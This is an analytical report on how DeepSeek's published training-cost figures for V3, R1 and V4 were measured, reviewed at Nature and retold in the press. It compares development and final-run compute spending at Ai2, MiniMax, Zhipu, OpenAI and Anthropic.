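In January 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated the rest, putting DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and were "confident" that it had invested more than $500 million in chips.

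Some of this is plausible. High-Flyer had been buying chips for years to run its trading models, and it invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted exports. A company that can use 2,048 chips for two months of pretraining must also have others for experiments and for serving customers.

As a measurement, though, the estimate has several weaknesses:

- SemiAnalysis refers readers who want more detail to its Accelerator Model, a commercial product, so most people cannot check how it arrived at 50,000 chips.
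- High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use some of them for trading. Only part of the cost belongs to AI development, and SemiAnalysis doesn't say how large a part.
- The total mixes very different chips. Patel and colleagues themselves warn that 50,000 Hopper chips are not 50,000 H100s, because the group includes the H20, a model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.
- The $944 million comes without a period, so it could be the operating cost of two years or of five.
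- The main figure seems to have changed. OODAloop, a technology news site, quoted the article as estimating server spending of about $1.3 billion, and the article now gives $1.6 billion.

The estimate is best read as DeepSeek and its parent's total spending on computing, somewhere in the high hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It doesn't contradict the $5.576 million, because the two figures measure different things. Patel and colleagues called the "$6M" headline wrong, and compared it to quoting one part from a product's bill of materials as the price of the product. That criticism is fair to make of the headlines but less fair to DeepSeek, which had given the total and what it excluded on the same page.

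The like-for-like comparison is with the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the same article puts at tens of millions of dollars. V3's final run was probably several times cheaper. Some of the gap reflects general progress. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

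DeepSeek had published the V3 figure a month before R1 became popular worldwide in late January 2025. Investors then concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value, as Law (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Could Have 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*.

Many reports had by then attached the number to the wrong model. Tom's Hardware reported in *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* that DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 for $6 million on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek had published those figures for V3 and had not yet published any for R1. The mistake happened to do little harm, because the full cost of training R1, including V3's pretraining, was almost $6 million by DeepSeek's figures.

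Other outlets overstated the cost instead. A Deccan Herald story on the SemiAnalysis estimate presented $1.3 billion, rather than $6 million, as the true cost of training DeepSeek's model. The larger figure was the price of servers that a hedge fund and an AI company use for many purposes over several years, but the story attributed all of it to one model. The two reported costs differed by a factor of more than 200, although neither original source contained an error that large.

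The *Nature* supplement caused more confusion in September 2025, when headlines gave $294,000 as the cost of the whole model. That figure covered only turning an existing model, which had cost $5.6 million, into a reasoning model. Comparing it with the price of training GPT-4 meant comparing the last 5 per cent of DeepSeek's project with GPT-4's entire final training run.

Some accounts made a smaller error by reporting that DeepSeek used 648 chips. DeepSeek had written "64*8", meaning 64 servers with 8 chips each, and the multiplication sign was lost in typesetting. Running 648 chips for the same hours would take about 185,000 GPU-hours and cost about $370,000, which doesn't match DeepSeek's table.

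*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research tasks, records a statement that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours, a thousand times too many. On 2,048 chips, that would take about 155 years. A human checker marked the statement correct. An AI checker caught the error but wrongly added that the $5.6 million was an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper.

Most of these mistakes came from leaving out the name of the model, the stage of training, or the unit. Anyone who quotes the figures can avoid them by writing, for example, "V3, all official training stages, 2.788 million H800-hours, at an assumed $2 an hour".

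### What has DeepSeek disclosed since?

DeepSeek has disclosed less about the compute and cost of training its newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them in detail. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. But the chapters on infrastructure and pretraining don't give the GPU-hours, number of training chips or cost, all of which DeepSeek gave in the introduction to the V3 report.

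The model formula still gives a compute figure for pretraining:

- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3
- V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula puts V4-Pro's training compute 3 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but it is too rough to show which side of the threshold the model is on, especially as it leaves out post-training. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them all as teachers for the final model. It doesn't disclose the compute this took, which was surely a larger share of the total than the 0.2 per cent it reported for V3's post-training. Pretraining also went less smoothly than V3's. DeepSeek reports sudden jumps in the loss, after which it had to return to an earlier point and repeat some of the work.

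The cost is much more uncertain than the compute, because those chapters don't identify the chips DeepSeek trained on, and outsiders need to know the type of chip to convert FLOP into GPU-hours and GPU-hours into dollars. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on H800s as efficiently as V3, pretraining would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. But the company tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028 because it "cannot buy the compute it needs".

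Where DeepSeek hasn't disclosed figures, some reporting has relied on guesswork. In September 2026, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), repeated a rumour that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters, and suggested that the run would need 50 to 60 trillion tokens and about 30,000 H100s. The article used an AI system's estimate of the model's specifications.

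## What did peer review at Nature check, and what could it not check?

R1's cost table has one advantage over DeepSeek's figures for V3 because outside researchers examined the paper containing it before publication. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Its subheading says the study shows how a start-up made R1 for $300,000. Readers could easily take that to mean *Nature* had confirmed the price.

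### What referees receive

At a journal such as *Nature*, review usually goes like this:

1. An editor decides whether the paper deserves review and invites specialists to act as referees.
2. The referees read the manuscript and its supplement, then write reports with questions and objections.
3. The authors revise the paper and answer each point in writing.
4. The referees read the answers and can ask again, after which the editor decides whether to publish.

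Referees usually work unpaid, alongside their own research. They don't normally receive invoices or cluster logs, the automatic records of which chips ran which job and for how long. They can ask for more data, but peer review relies on authors to report honestly what happened in their own laboratory. That is reasonable in much of science, because other laboratories can repeat an important experiment and check the result. But repeating a training run would not show what the developer paid for the original.

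R1's referees had access to the model itself, which is rare for a commercial system. DeepSeek had put R1's parameters online in January 2025, so a referee who doubted a test score could run the model and check it. But the parameters contain no record of how many chips were used to train the model or how long training took.

The referees could also have checked whether the reported time was feasible. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps in 198 hours come to about 69 seconds per step. Each step used 512 answers and DeepSeek had 512 chips, which left roughly 69 seconds of one chip's time to write, score and learn from each answer. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains how the company saved time, for example by scoring answers while other work continued and by using a training method that doesn't need the second large model older methods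 use to predict rewards. Someone who had trained similar models could judge from this whether 69 seconds was realistic, but not whether there had been other runs.

### What the referees asked about

*Nature* released DeepSeek's exchanges with the referees alongside the paper. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek responded to the referees' comments by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

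Media reports in January 2025 suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have been a cheap way to acquire abilities that OpenAI had paid to develop. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. In the supplement, the company adds that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

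The referees could not check this denial against the training data, which DeepSeek has not published. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure. Review did get a specific statement from DeepSeek in writing, so the company can't claim that it was misunderstood if a document or a former employee later contradicts the statement.

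The referees' questions led to better evidence about the test scores. A model can do well on an exam because it saw the questions during training, a problem known as contamination. *Nature*'s editorial on the R1 paper, "Bring us your LLMs" (2025), used contamination as an example of what review can improve. Referees had asked about it, and DeepSeek responded by describing its precautions and adding results on newer tests.

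According to the supplement, DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared ten consecutive words or word fragments with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the pretraining data. The company concedes that the filter misses paraphrased questions, so tests published before 2024 may still be contaminated. But it also reported results for the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. That exam took place after R1's release, so R1 could not have seen the questions. Anyone who doubts the result can download the model and give it the same exam, but there is no comparable way to check a reported number of GPU-hours.

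The paper even includes test scores that neither DeepSeek nor the referees measured. According to the supplement, DeepSeek had difficulty accessing OpenAI's o1 model from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's official reports.

### How the paper changed

The preprint and the *Nature* version differ in several ways:

| Subject | Preprint, January 2025 | *Nature* version, September 2025 |
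|---|---|---|
| Training data | General description | Breakdown by type and task, and a description of V3-Base's data |
| Text from OpenAI's models | No statement | Denial of deliberate use; admission that web pages contained some |
| Overlap with test questions | No account of filtering | Filtering method and its limits |
| Safety | Brief remarks | A report of about eleven pages |
| Versions between V3-Base and R1 | Training stages described | Test scores for each intermediate version |
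| Cost of R1 | None | 147,000 GPU-hours, $294,000 |

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who also reviewed the paper, still thinks people describe such models in terms that are too human. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he points out that R1-Zero's training rewarded every token in a successful answer, including those in dead ends. The text it writes before answering may therefore reveal little about how it reaches the answer. But he also says that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms.

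A reader's undated notes, *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, describe a more suspicious difference. The preprint's graph of R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME stopped at about 8,500 training steps, while the graph in *Nature* continues to 10,000 and is flat over the added steps. The writer suspects that DeepSeek artificially extended the line to match its other graphs.

If the run had stopped at 8,500 steps, it would have needed about 18 per cent less computation than a run of 10,400 steps. But DeepSeek may simply have plotted only part of the run in the preprint, and accuracy often levels off towards the end of training. The supplement also tracks how often R1-Zero used the word "wait", and that count rises sharply after step 8,000 and keeps changing to the end of the graph. If the run had stopped at 8,500 steps, DeepSeek would have had to invent those later counts too. Anyone with the training logs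 could quickly check when the run ended.

### Did anyone ask about the cost?

Tunstall and Kambhampati spoke to reporters about their reviews, but neither Scientific American nor Science News mentions a referee asking about cost or compute. However, the cost table first appeared in the reviewed version. A referee may have prompted it, or DeepSeek may have added it without being asked, since a low figure was good publicity.

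Nobody seems to have examined the passage closely. A referee checking the arithmetic would probably have noticed that four days is 96 hours, not 80. *Nature* prints a notice on the supplement that it is unedited and in the authors' format. Elsewhere DeepSeek writes that it carried out "data contamination" when it means decontamination. These slips are harmless, but the cost table is in the part of the publication that gets the least editorial attention.

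A more important question about the table is which stages it covers. DeepSeek made R1 in several steps after R1-Zero:

1. It trained V3-Base on a small set of worked examples (the version called Dev1).
2. It applied reinforcement learning to the result (Dev2).
3. It went back to V3-Base and trained it on about 800,000 new examples, some of them produced with the help of the earlier versions (Dev3).
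4. It applied reinforcement learning again, which gave R1.

The table gives a single figure of 41,000 GPU-hours for "DeepSeek-R1". DeepSeek doesn't explain whether that figure includes all four steps or only the last one.

Leaving out the training on examples would barely change the R1 total. Suppose each of the 800,000 examples had 10,000 tokens, which is generous, and DeepSeek went through them three times, the most that the supplement mentions. That makes 24 billion tokens. At V3's published rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, this would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, or 3 per cent of the R1 total. Leaving out a round of reinforcement learning could matter much more, since R1-Zero's took 101,000 GPU-hours. A referee could have cleared this up by asking DeepSeek one simple question.

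*Nature*'s referees also did not review the larger part of the cost. About 95 per cent of the combined bill for V3 and R1 comes from DeepSeek's self-published V3 report. In the supplement's summary of V3, DeepSeek praises the model's "remarkable cost efficiency" but gives no figure for a referee to question.

Kambhampati's description of the training method helps explain why the cheap reinforcement learning stage depends so heavily on the expensive base model. The model makes several guesses at each problem, and training rewards the correct ones. If every guess is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on a model that can already guess right some of the time, and DeepSeek had paid for that ability when it trained V3-Base.

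### A critic's view of the review

In a 2026 critique of the R1 paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, Huimin Peng of Guilin Medical University questions how much DeepSeek disclosed about its data, whether others could reproduce the work, the claims of cost-efficiency, and the peer review. Peng's proposed remedies include standard documentation for training data and independent auditing.

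Peng's best-supported complaint is about data. In a later account for general readers, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, Peng acknowledges that the supplement lists how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used. But the supplement doesn't explain exactly where the material came from, how the company collected it or whether there were copyright problems.

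The Foundation Model Transparency Index supports Peng on this. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the Index, quotes the *Nature* supplement as evidence but still gives DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. It also quotes a DeepSeek policy page that describes obtaining proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. According to the supplement, V3-Base's data came exclusively from web pages and e-books. Both can be true if DeepSeek used the licensed data for other models or later stages of training, but an outsider can't tell whether it did.

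Because the training data is missing, another laboratory also can't check the cost figures by retraining V3-Base and comparing the GPU hours. It would need the same 14.8 trillion tokens, or at least a good idea of what was in them.

Some of Peng's other objections are weaker. Peng argues that the safety tests are static and would miss malicious users who look for new ways to attack the model. That is a fair general point, but the supplement does include tests of jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. Peng also faults the paper for not discussing who is responsible when R1 produces something harmful. That question is important for lawmakers but has little to do with whether a paper on a training method is sound.

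Peng's proposal addresses the right problem with the cost figure. More thorough refereeing could have produced a clearer table, but only an auditor with access to records could have confirmed the hours.

### A reviewed paper, a technical report and a blog post

DeepSeek's V3 report, which no journal had reviewed, is more informative about its cost figure than the R1 paper, because it states what the total excludes. The two publications and a company blog post compare as follows:

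| | Company blog post | V3 technical report | R1 paper in *Nature* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The company chooses; often none | Chip type, GPU-hours, assumed price | Chip type, GPU-hours, assumed price |
| Exclusions | The company chooses | Stated | Not stated |
| Who can insist on answers before publication | No one outside the company | No one outside the company | The editor and referees |
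| Correction afterwards | The company can edit or delete the page | The company can post a new version; old ones stay public | The journal can publish a correction or retract the paper |

A company's blog post may contain little information about training compute. Anthropic, for example, gave only an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its recent Claude models, without the chip-hours or model sizes that readers could use to calculate a total.

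A journal's main advantage is that its editor can refuse to publish until the authors answer the referees. DeepSeek answered its referees but did not respond when Science News asked for comment. Authors also risk more by misreporting in a journal, because a retraction is public and permanent and affects the reputation of everyone who signed the paper. Readers therefore have some reason to trust the R1 figures more than the same table on a company's website. But this reason is based on incentives, and it would apply even if the referees had skipped the table.

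Few companies accept these conditions voluntarily. Tunstall called the R1 review "a very welcome precedent", and Sun said that other firms should do the same. But DeepSeek went back to publishing its own technical report for V4, so no referee could ask for the missing GPU-hours.

### A question that conferences already ask

Much AI research appears at conferences, and some of these ask authors a standard question about compute. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to include a completed checklist with their paper. On the checklist, it asks for the type of processor, the memory and the running time that each experiment needs. In the guidelines, it also asks authors to estimate the total compute and to disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because of preliminary or failed runs.

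The R1 paper would have easily met the first part of this, since DeepSeek gives the chips and hours for its main training runs and adds them up. The paper does less well on the last part, because readers can only infer from its mention of preparatory work that the project took more compute than the table includes.

Authors can satisfy the NeurIPS question by saying whether there was additional compute, without saying how much. They may also answer "no" to an item if they give a reason. Still, a journal that put the same question to everyone who submits an AI paper would get a plain statement of what the total leaves out, which is the most obvious omission from the R1 table.

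There is some evidence that checklists change what authors report. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a similar checklist that language-processing conferences introduced in 2020. They found that after that, papers reported more about efficiency, training settings and other details. But authors filled in the checklist themselves, so the responses show only what they said they had included. A checklist can prompt honest researchers to report GPU-hours, but it doesn't help referees verify them.

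### What replication adds

Other researchers can test R1's method by using it themselves. Tunstall cited such attempts when he discussed the suspicion that DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI. They had convinced him that reinforcement learning alone can produce very strong results, so DeepSeek probably had no need to copy. The same reasoning applies to cost, because if other teams get large improvements from a short period of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek more plausibly did too.

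A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had trouble replicating DeepSeek's result at first (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). They applied DeepSeek's training method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the trained model scored 30 points on AIME 2024, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported for the same starting model. The team suspected that the R1 preprint had left out critical details. After they made several changes of their own, their model reached 50 points in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

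The *Nature* supplement later gave the settings for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens to each question. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek updated the frozen copy of the model that is used to keep training from drifting too far. These details help anyone repeating the work and are one of the clearest benefits of the longer, reviewed version.

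The ByteDance result supports DeepSeek's claims about efficiency. A separate team matched the score with fewer steps, so DeepSeek's result on that model did not require a large hidden effort. But the experiment used a dense model with 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, spread over many expert sub-networks. Repeating the full-sized run would take 512 suitable chips for more than a week, which few outside groups can spare.

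Even a perfect replication would not confirm DeepSeek's reported cost. Suppose another laboratory started from V3-Base, followed the published recipe on 512 H800s and matched R1-Zero after 200 hours. That would be strong evidence that DeepSeek's figure of 198 hours is possible. But DeepSeek could still have needed three attempts before one worked, and the replication would not reveal this because it started with the recipe those attempts had produced. A failed replication would also be hard to interpret. If the second laboratory needed 600 hours, DeepSeek might have understated its time, or the laboratory might have written slower software.

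## How much spending lies outside the published figure?

DeepSeek's published training costs for V3 and R1 leave out experiments and failed attempts, and outsiders cannot reconstruct that work from the finished models. Few developers have published measurements of this work. The best records come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that releases its models' data and code along with their parameters. Ai2 has measured its development work for two generations of models, and the results differed greatly.

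### What Ai2 measured

In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) estimated the carbon emissions and water use of Ai2's OLMo models. This required estimating the electricity used in every run, which is also a reasonable measure of how much computing each run involved. They recorded the power draw of the chips in one server several times a second throughout each run, multiplied it by the number of servers, and added 12 to 20 per cent for cooling and other data-centre overheads.

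Before the final training runs, Ai2 did 813 development runs to test settings and data mixtures, and to predict from small models how larger ones would behave. The development runs used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so development accounted for about a third of the total electricity.

Even this careful count depends on how Ai2 separated development from final training. The 913 megawatt-hours for final training include six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those models as development raises development energy from 50 to 66 per cent of final training energy.

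The paper's electricity figures are a safer basis for comparing development with final runs than its total of 1.65 million GPU-hours, which probably omits final runs on other machines, such as an early model that Ai2 trained on the LUMI supercomputer. By that total, development would have taken 41 per cent of GPU time, leaving only 970,000 hours for the final runs. To use 913 megawatt-hours in that time, each GPU would have had to draw more than an H100's maximum power.

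A year later, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, did the same for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the project would have cost:

| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs, all versions | 1,485,000 | $3.0 million |
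| Development | 6,850,000 | $13.7 million |
| Total | 8,335,000 | $16.7 million |

Ai2 used 4.6 times as much chip time on development as on the final runs. The total excludes another 4.9 million chip hours that Ai2 spent creating training examples on a government supercomputer, because the AMD chips there are not comparable with H100s. A DeepSeek-style figure for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would have been about $2.4 million, a seventh of the project's $16.7 million total. The rest of the money also paid for the other three versions, so it would be unfair to attribute the full amount to that one model.

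The 2026 paper puts development at 82 per cent of total compute and compares this with "~50%" in the earlier study. The earlier figure was a percentage of final training compute, which makes development about a third of the total. Development's share therefore rose from about a third to 82 per cent, a larger increase than the paper's comparison suggests.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to post-training, where each new stage has its own settings and data to test. Development took more than 91 per cent of the chip time in every post-training stage. But it also took 68.5 per cent in pretraining, about twice its share in the earlier project, so the extra stages can't be the whole explanation. Ai2 seems to have experimented more at every step.

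Both sets of figures are self-reported. Ai2 wants developers to disclose their environmental impact, so it has a mild interest in showing that the hidden part is large. But it measured real runs on its own machines and published the results in enough detail for readers to find the problems above.

### Research budgets in Hong Kong

Commercial developers rarely publish anything like Ai2's logs, but companies must publish accounts before they sell shares to the public. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (which now calls itself Z.ai), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies disclosed in their listing documents how much they spent on computing for research and development (R&D), which covers experiments and final runs.

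According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, 45 per cent of its total expenses and nearly three times its revenue. Zhipu spent $183 million in the first half of that year, 59 per cent of its expenses. Both companies spent far more on R&D compute than on staff or on running models for customers.

MiniMax's published figure of $0.53 million for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model is less than half a per cent of its spending on R&D compute for the year.

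Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of each company's spending went into final training runs. They calculated what each released model's training compute would cost to rent, assuming H800 chips, 15 to 35 per cent utilisation during pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They compared each year's spending with the cost of the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later, because companies pay for training before they release a model.

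They set the results beside an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI:

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Source of that total | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | Estimate from media reports | 9.6% |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Listing document | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Listing document | 22.6% |

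The final training runs of OpenAI models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million. Epoch AI based its account of OpenAI's spending on media reporting, so neither this figure nor the one for total spending comes from published accounts. For the Chinese companies, the figure for total spending comes from a formal document, but the cost of the final runs is still an outside estimate.

It is less clear how closely accountants examined the compute totals. A Hong Kong prospectus includes a report by independent accountants, normally as its first appendix. Epoch AI cites pages in that appendix for revenue, total expenses and staff costs, but pages in the main text for R&D compute. The compute totals should be consistent with the audited expenses, but the accountants may not have separately examined how much of those expenses went to compute.

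The MiniMax and Zhipu figures also have weaknesses. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs make up about 12 per cent of MiniMax's R&D compute instead of 23 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research that went into Hailuo from the R&D total. Zhipu's total covers fees to outside computing suppliers but not the hardware it owns, so its true R&D spending was higher and the share of final runs probably lower.

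Epoch AI also gives two figures for MiniMax, $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025 and $141 million for a period that contains those quarters and one more, so either the definitions differ or one figure is wrong. Denain and Wu's article puts chip utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, a difference that could change the estimated cost of that stage severalfold.

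None of this overturns the main finding. Even if MiniMax's final runs had cost twice the estimate, more than half of its R&D compute would have gone to other work.

### How far Anthropic's accounts help

Anthropic's spending is now better documented than OpenAI's, because it has applied to list its shares in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Figures for the years between come from several kinds of source:

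| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | Epoch AI's figure |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | Prospectus, as reported by the press |
| January to June 2026 | $8.945 billion | Public filing |
| July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI's figure, for a quarter with unaudited accounts |

Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives the 2025 figure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the one for early 2026. Nolan (2026) reported on the leaked prospectus in September, about a month before the public filing, in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*.

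The $10 billion is probably based on the third-quarter results that Anthropic added to the filing two weeks before Epoch AI published its figures. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these quarterly statements are unaudited. American rules require a listing document to include audited annual accounts, so the full-year figures should be more reliable.

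The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the numbers in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), whose cover carries the standard warning that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But investors can sue over false statements in such a document, which gives a company a much stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

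Reports based on unnamed sources had come close to some of these numbers. Epoch AI used reporting by The Information, a technology news site, to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers in 2025, a total 7 per cent below the figure in the prospectus. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) cited reports of about $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second, and the filing later showed almost exactly that total for the two quarters.

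The same reporting was much less useful for Anthropic's total expenses in 2025. Epoch AI calculated $9.7 billion, but the revenue and operating loss in the prospectus imply more than $12.6 billion. Epoch AI had started from a projected loss that excluded depreciation and some other items, which may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic's accounts show that a single training run costs little compared with the company's budget. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models, would take about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $190 million. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter was about 50 times that amount.

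Much of that bill, however, pays for running Claude for customers rather than for training. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took 40 per cent of the compute spending in 2025. The share may have changed a great deal since, as Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

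Spending also does not rise in proportion to the amount of computing. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Part of the increase in spending since 2023 therefore reflects higher prices.

A company's own breakdown would be more useful than any of these estimates. Anthropic's published snapshot of its compute allocation is a start, but the split is self-reported, and METR did not complete its planned check of it.

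### Models that start from someone else's

The gap is widest when a developer starts with a model that another company has already trained. In January 2025 the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1, a reasoning model that it said had cost less than $450. Weeks later a team led from Stanford University released s1, which news reports said had cost under $50. Both teams took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little further on new examples.

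| | Sky-T1 | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| New training examples | 17,000 | 1,000 |
| Model that wrote the solutions | Alibaba's QwQ | Google's Gemini |
| Chips and time | 8 H100s for 19 hours | 16 H100s for 26 minutes |
| GPU-hours | 152 | 7 |

The arithmetic is sound, since at about $3 an hour Sky-T1's 152 GPU-hours cost roughly $450 and s1's seven cost about $20. But neither price includes training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that each team started from. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, 18 trillion tokens would require about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, that would take 2.4 million GPU-hours, more than 300,000 times as many as fine-tuning s1.

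The prices also leave out the training of QwQ and Gemini, which supplied the worked solutions, and the teams' own experiments. The Stanford team chose its 1,000 examples from a collection of 59,000. To show that 1,000 were enough, it also trained a version on the whole collection. That run took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as training on the 1,000 examples.

Both teams named the model they started from, and their figures are correct as the cost of adding this skill to a capable open model. The figures don't show that a newcomer could build a reasoning model for $50 if no one had released Qwen.

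The $4.6 million training cost reported for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, has weaker support. CNBC reported the figure, citing an unnamed source. In a Reddit Q&A, Moonshot's staff replied that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments.

Moonshot didn't offer another figure or say what the $4.6 million covered. The amount is plausible for one stage of the work. Moonshot had reported that Kimi K2, the underlying model, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If pretraining was as efficient as DeepSeek's was for V3, it would have cost about $4.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The leaked figure might therefore cover pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that made K2 a reasoning model. It might equally cover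 only the reinforcement learning. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell without GPU-hours or a list of stages, and by the company's own account the figure would still exclude a major part of the cost.

### Why one developer's ratio does not fit another

It is tempting to take a published figure for a final run and multiply it by a known ratio to get the full cost of development. Applying the ratios above to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 gives very different answers:

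| Ratio taken from | Total ÷ final runs | Implied total for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2, earlier OLMo models (electricity) | 1.5 | $8 million |
| MiniMax (spending) | 4.4 | $25 million |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 (GPU-hours) | 5.6 | $31 million |
| Zhipu (spending) | 8.1 | $45 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 (spending) | 10.4 | $58 million |

The highest ratio is seven times the lowest, and the ratios for Ai2's two projects differ by a factor of almost four. Four of the five ratios are above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed. However, the company ratios cover a whole year's research, so they include work that may never lead to a released model.

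Part of the spread comes from the units. Chips tend to be less busy during experiments than in a final run, because they wait between jobs, and jobs fail or need debugging. Denain and Wu point out that a dollar of research therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. A ratio of ten in dollars could be much lower in FLOP, so it should not be used to scale up a compute figure. The GPU-hours for Olmo 3 have the same problem, because during reinforcement learning the chips that updated the model were idle about three quarters of the time while other chips finished generating answers.

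Timing also affects the company ratios. Part of this year's research budget goes to next year's models, which are usually larger. If a developer's spending grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic, it grows by about 41 per cent each quarter, so comparing the same model with the budget from one quarter later would raise the ratio by that much. A developer that releases many models from one research programme will also have a lower ratio than one that does the same research and releases a single model.

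Developers also differ in how much they have to find out for themselves. A company at the frontier must test many ideas that fail, while a follower can read papers, hire people who know what worked, or train on a leading model's answers. Followers should therefore spend a larger share on final runs, and MiniMax does. Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges, which might have saved it some research. Zhipu is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI concludes that both companies still had to pay for experiments despite learning from others. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show how much a follower saves.

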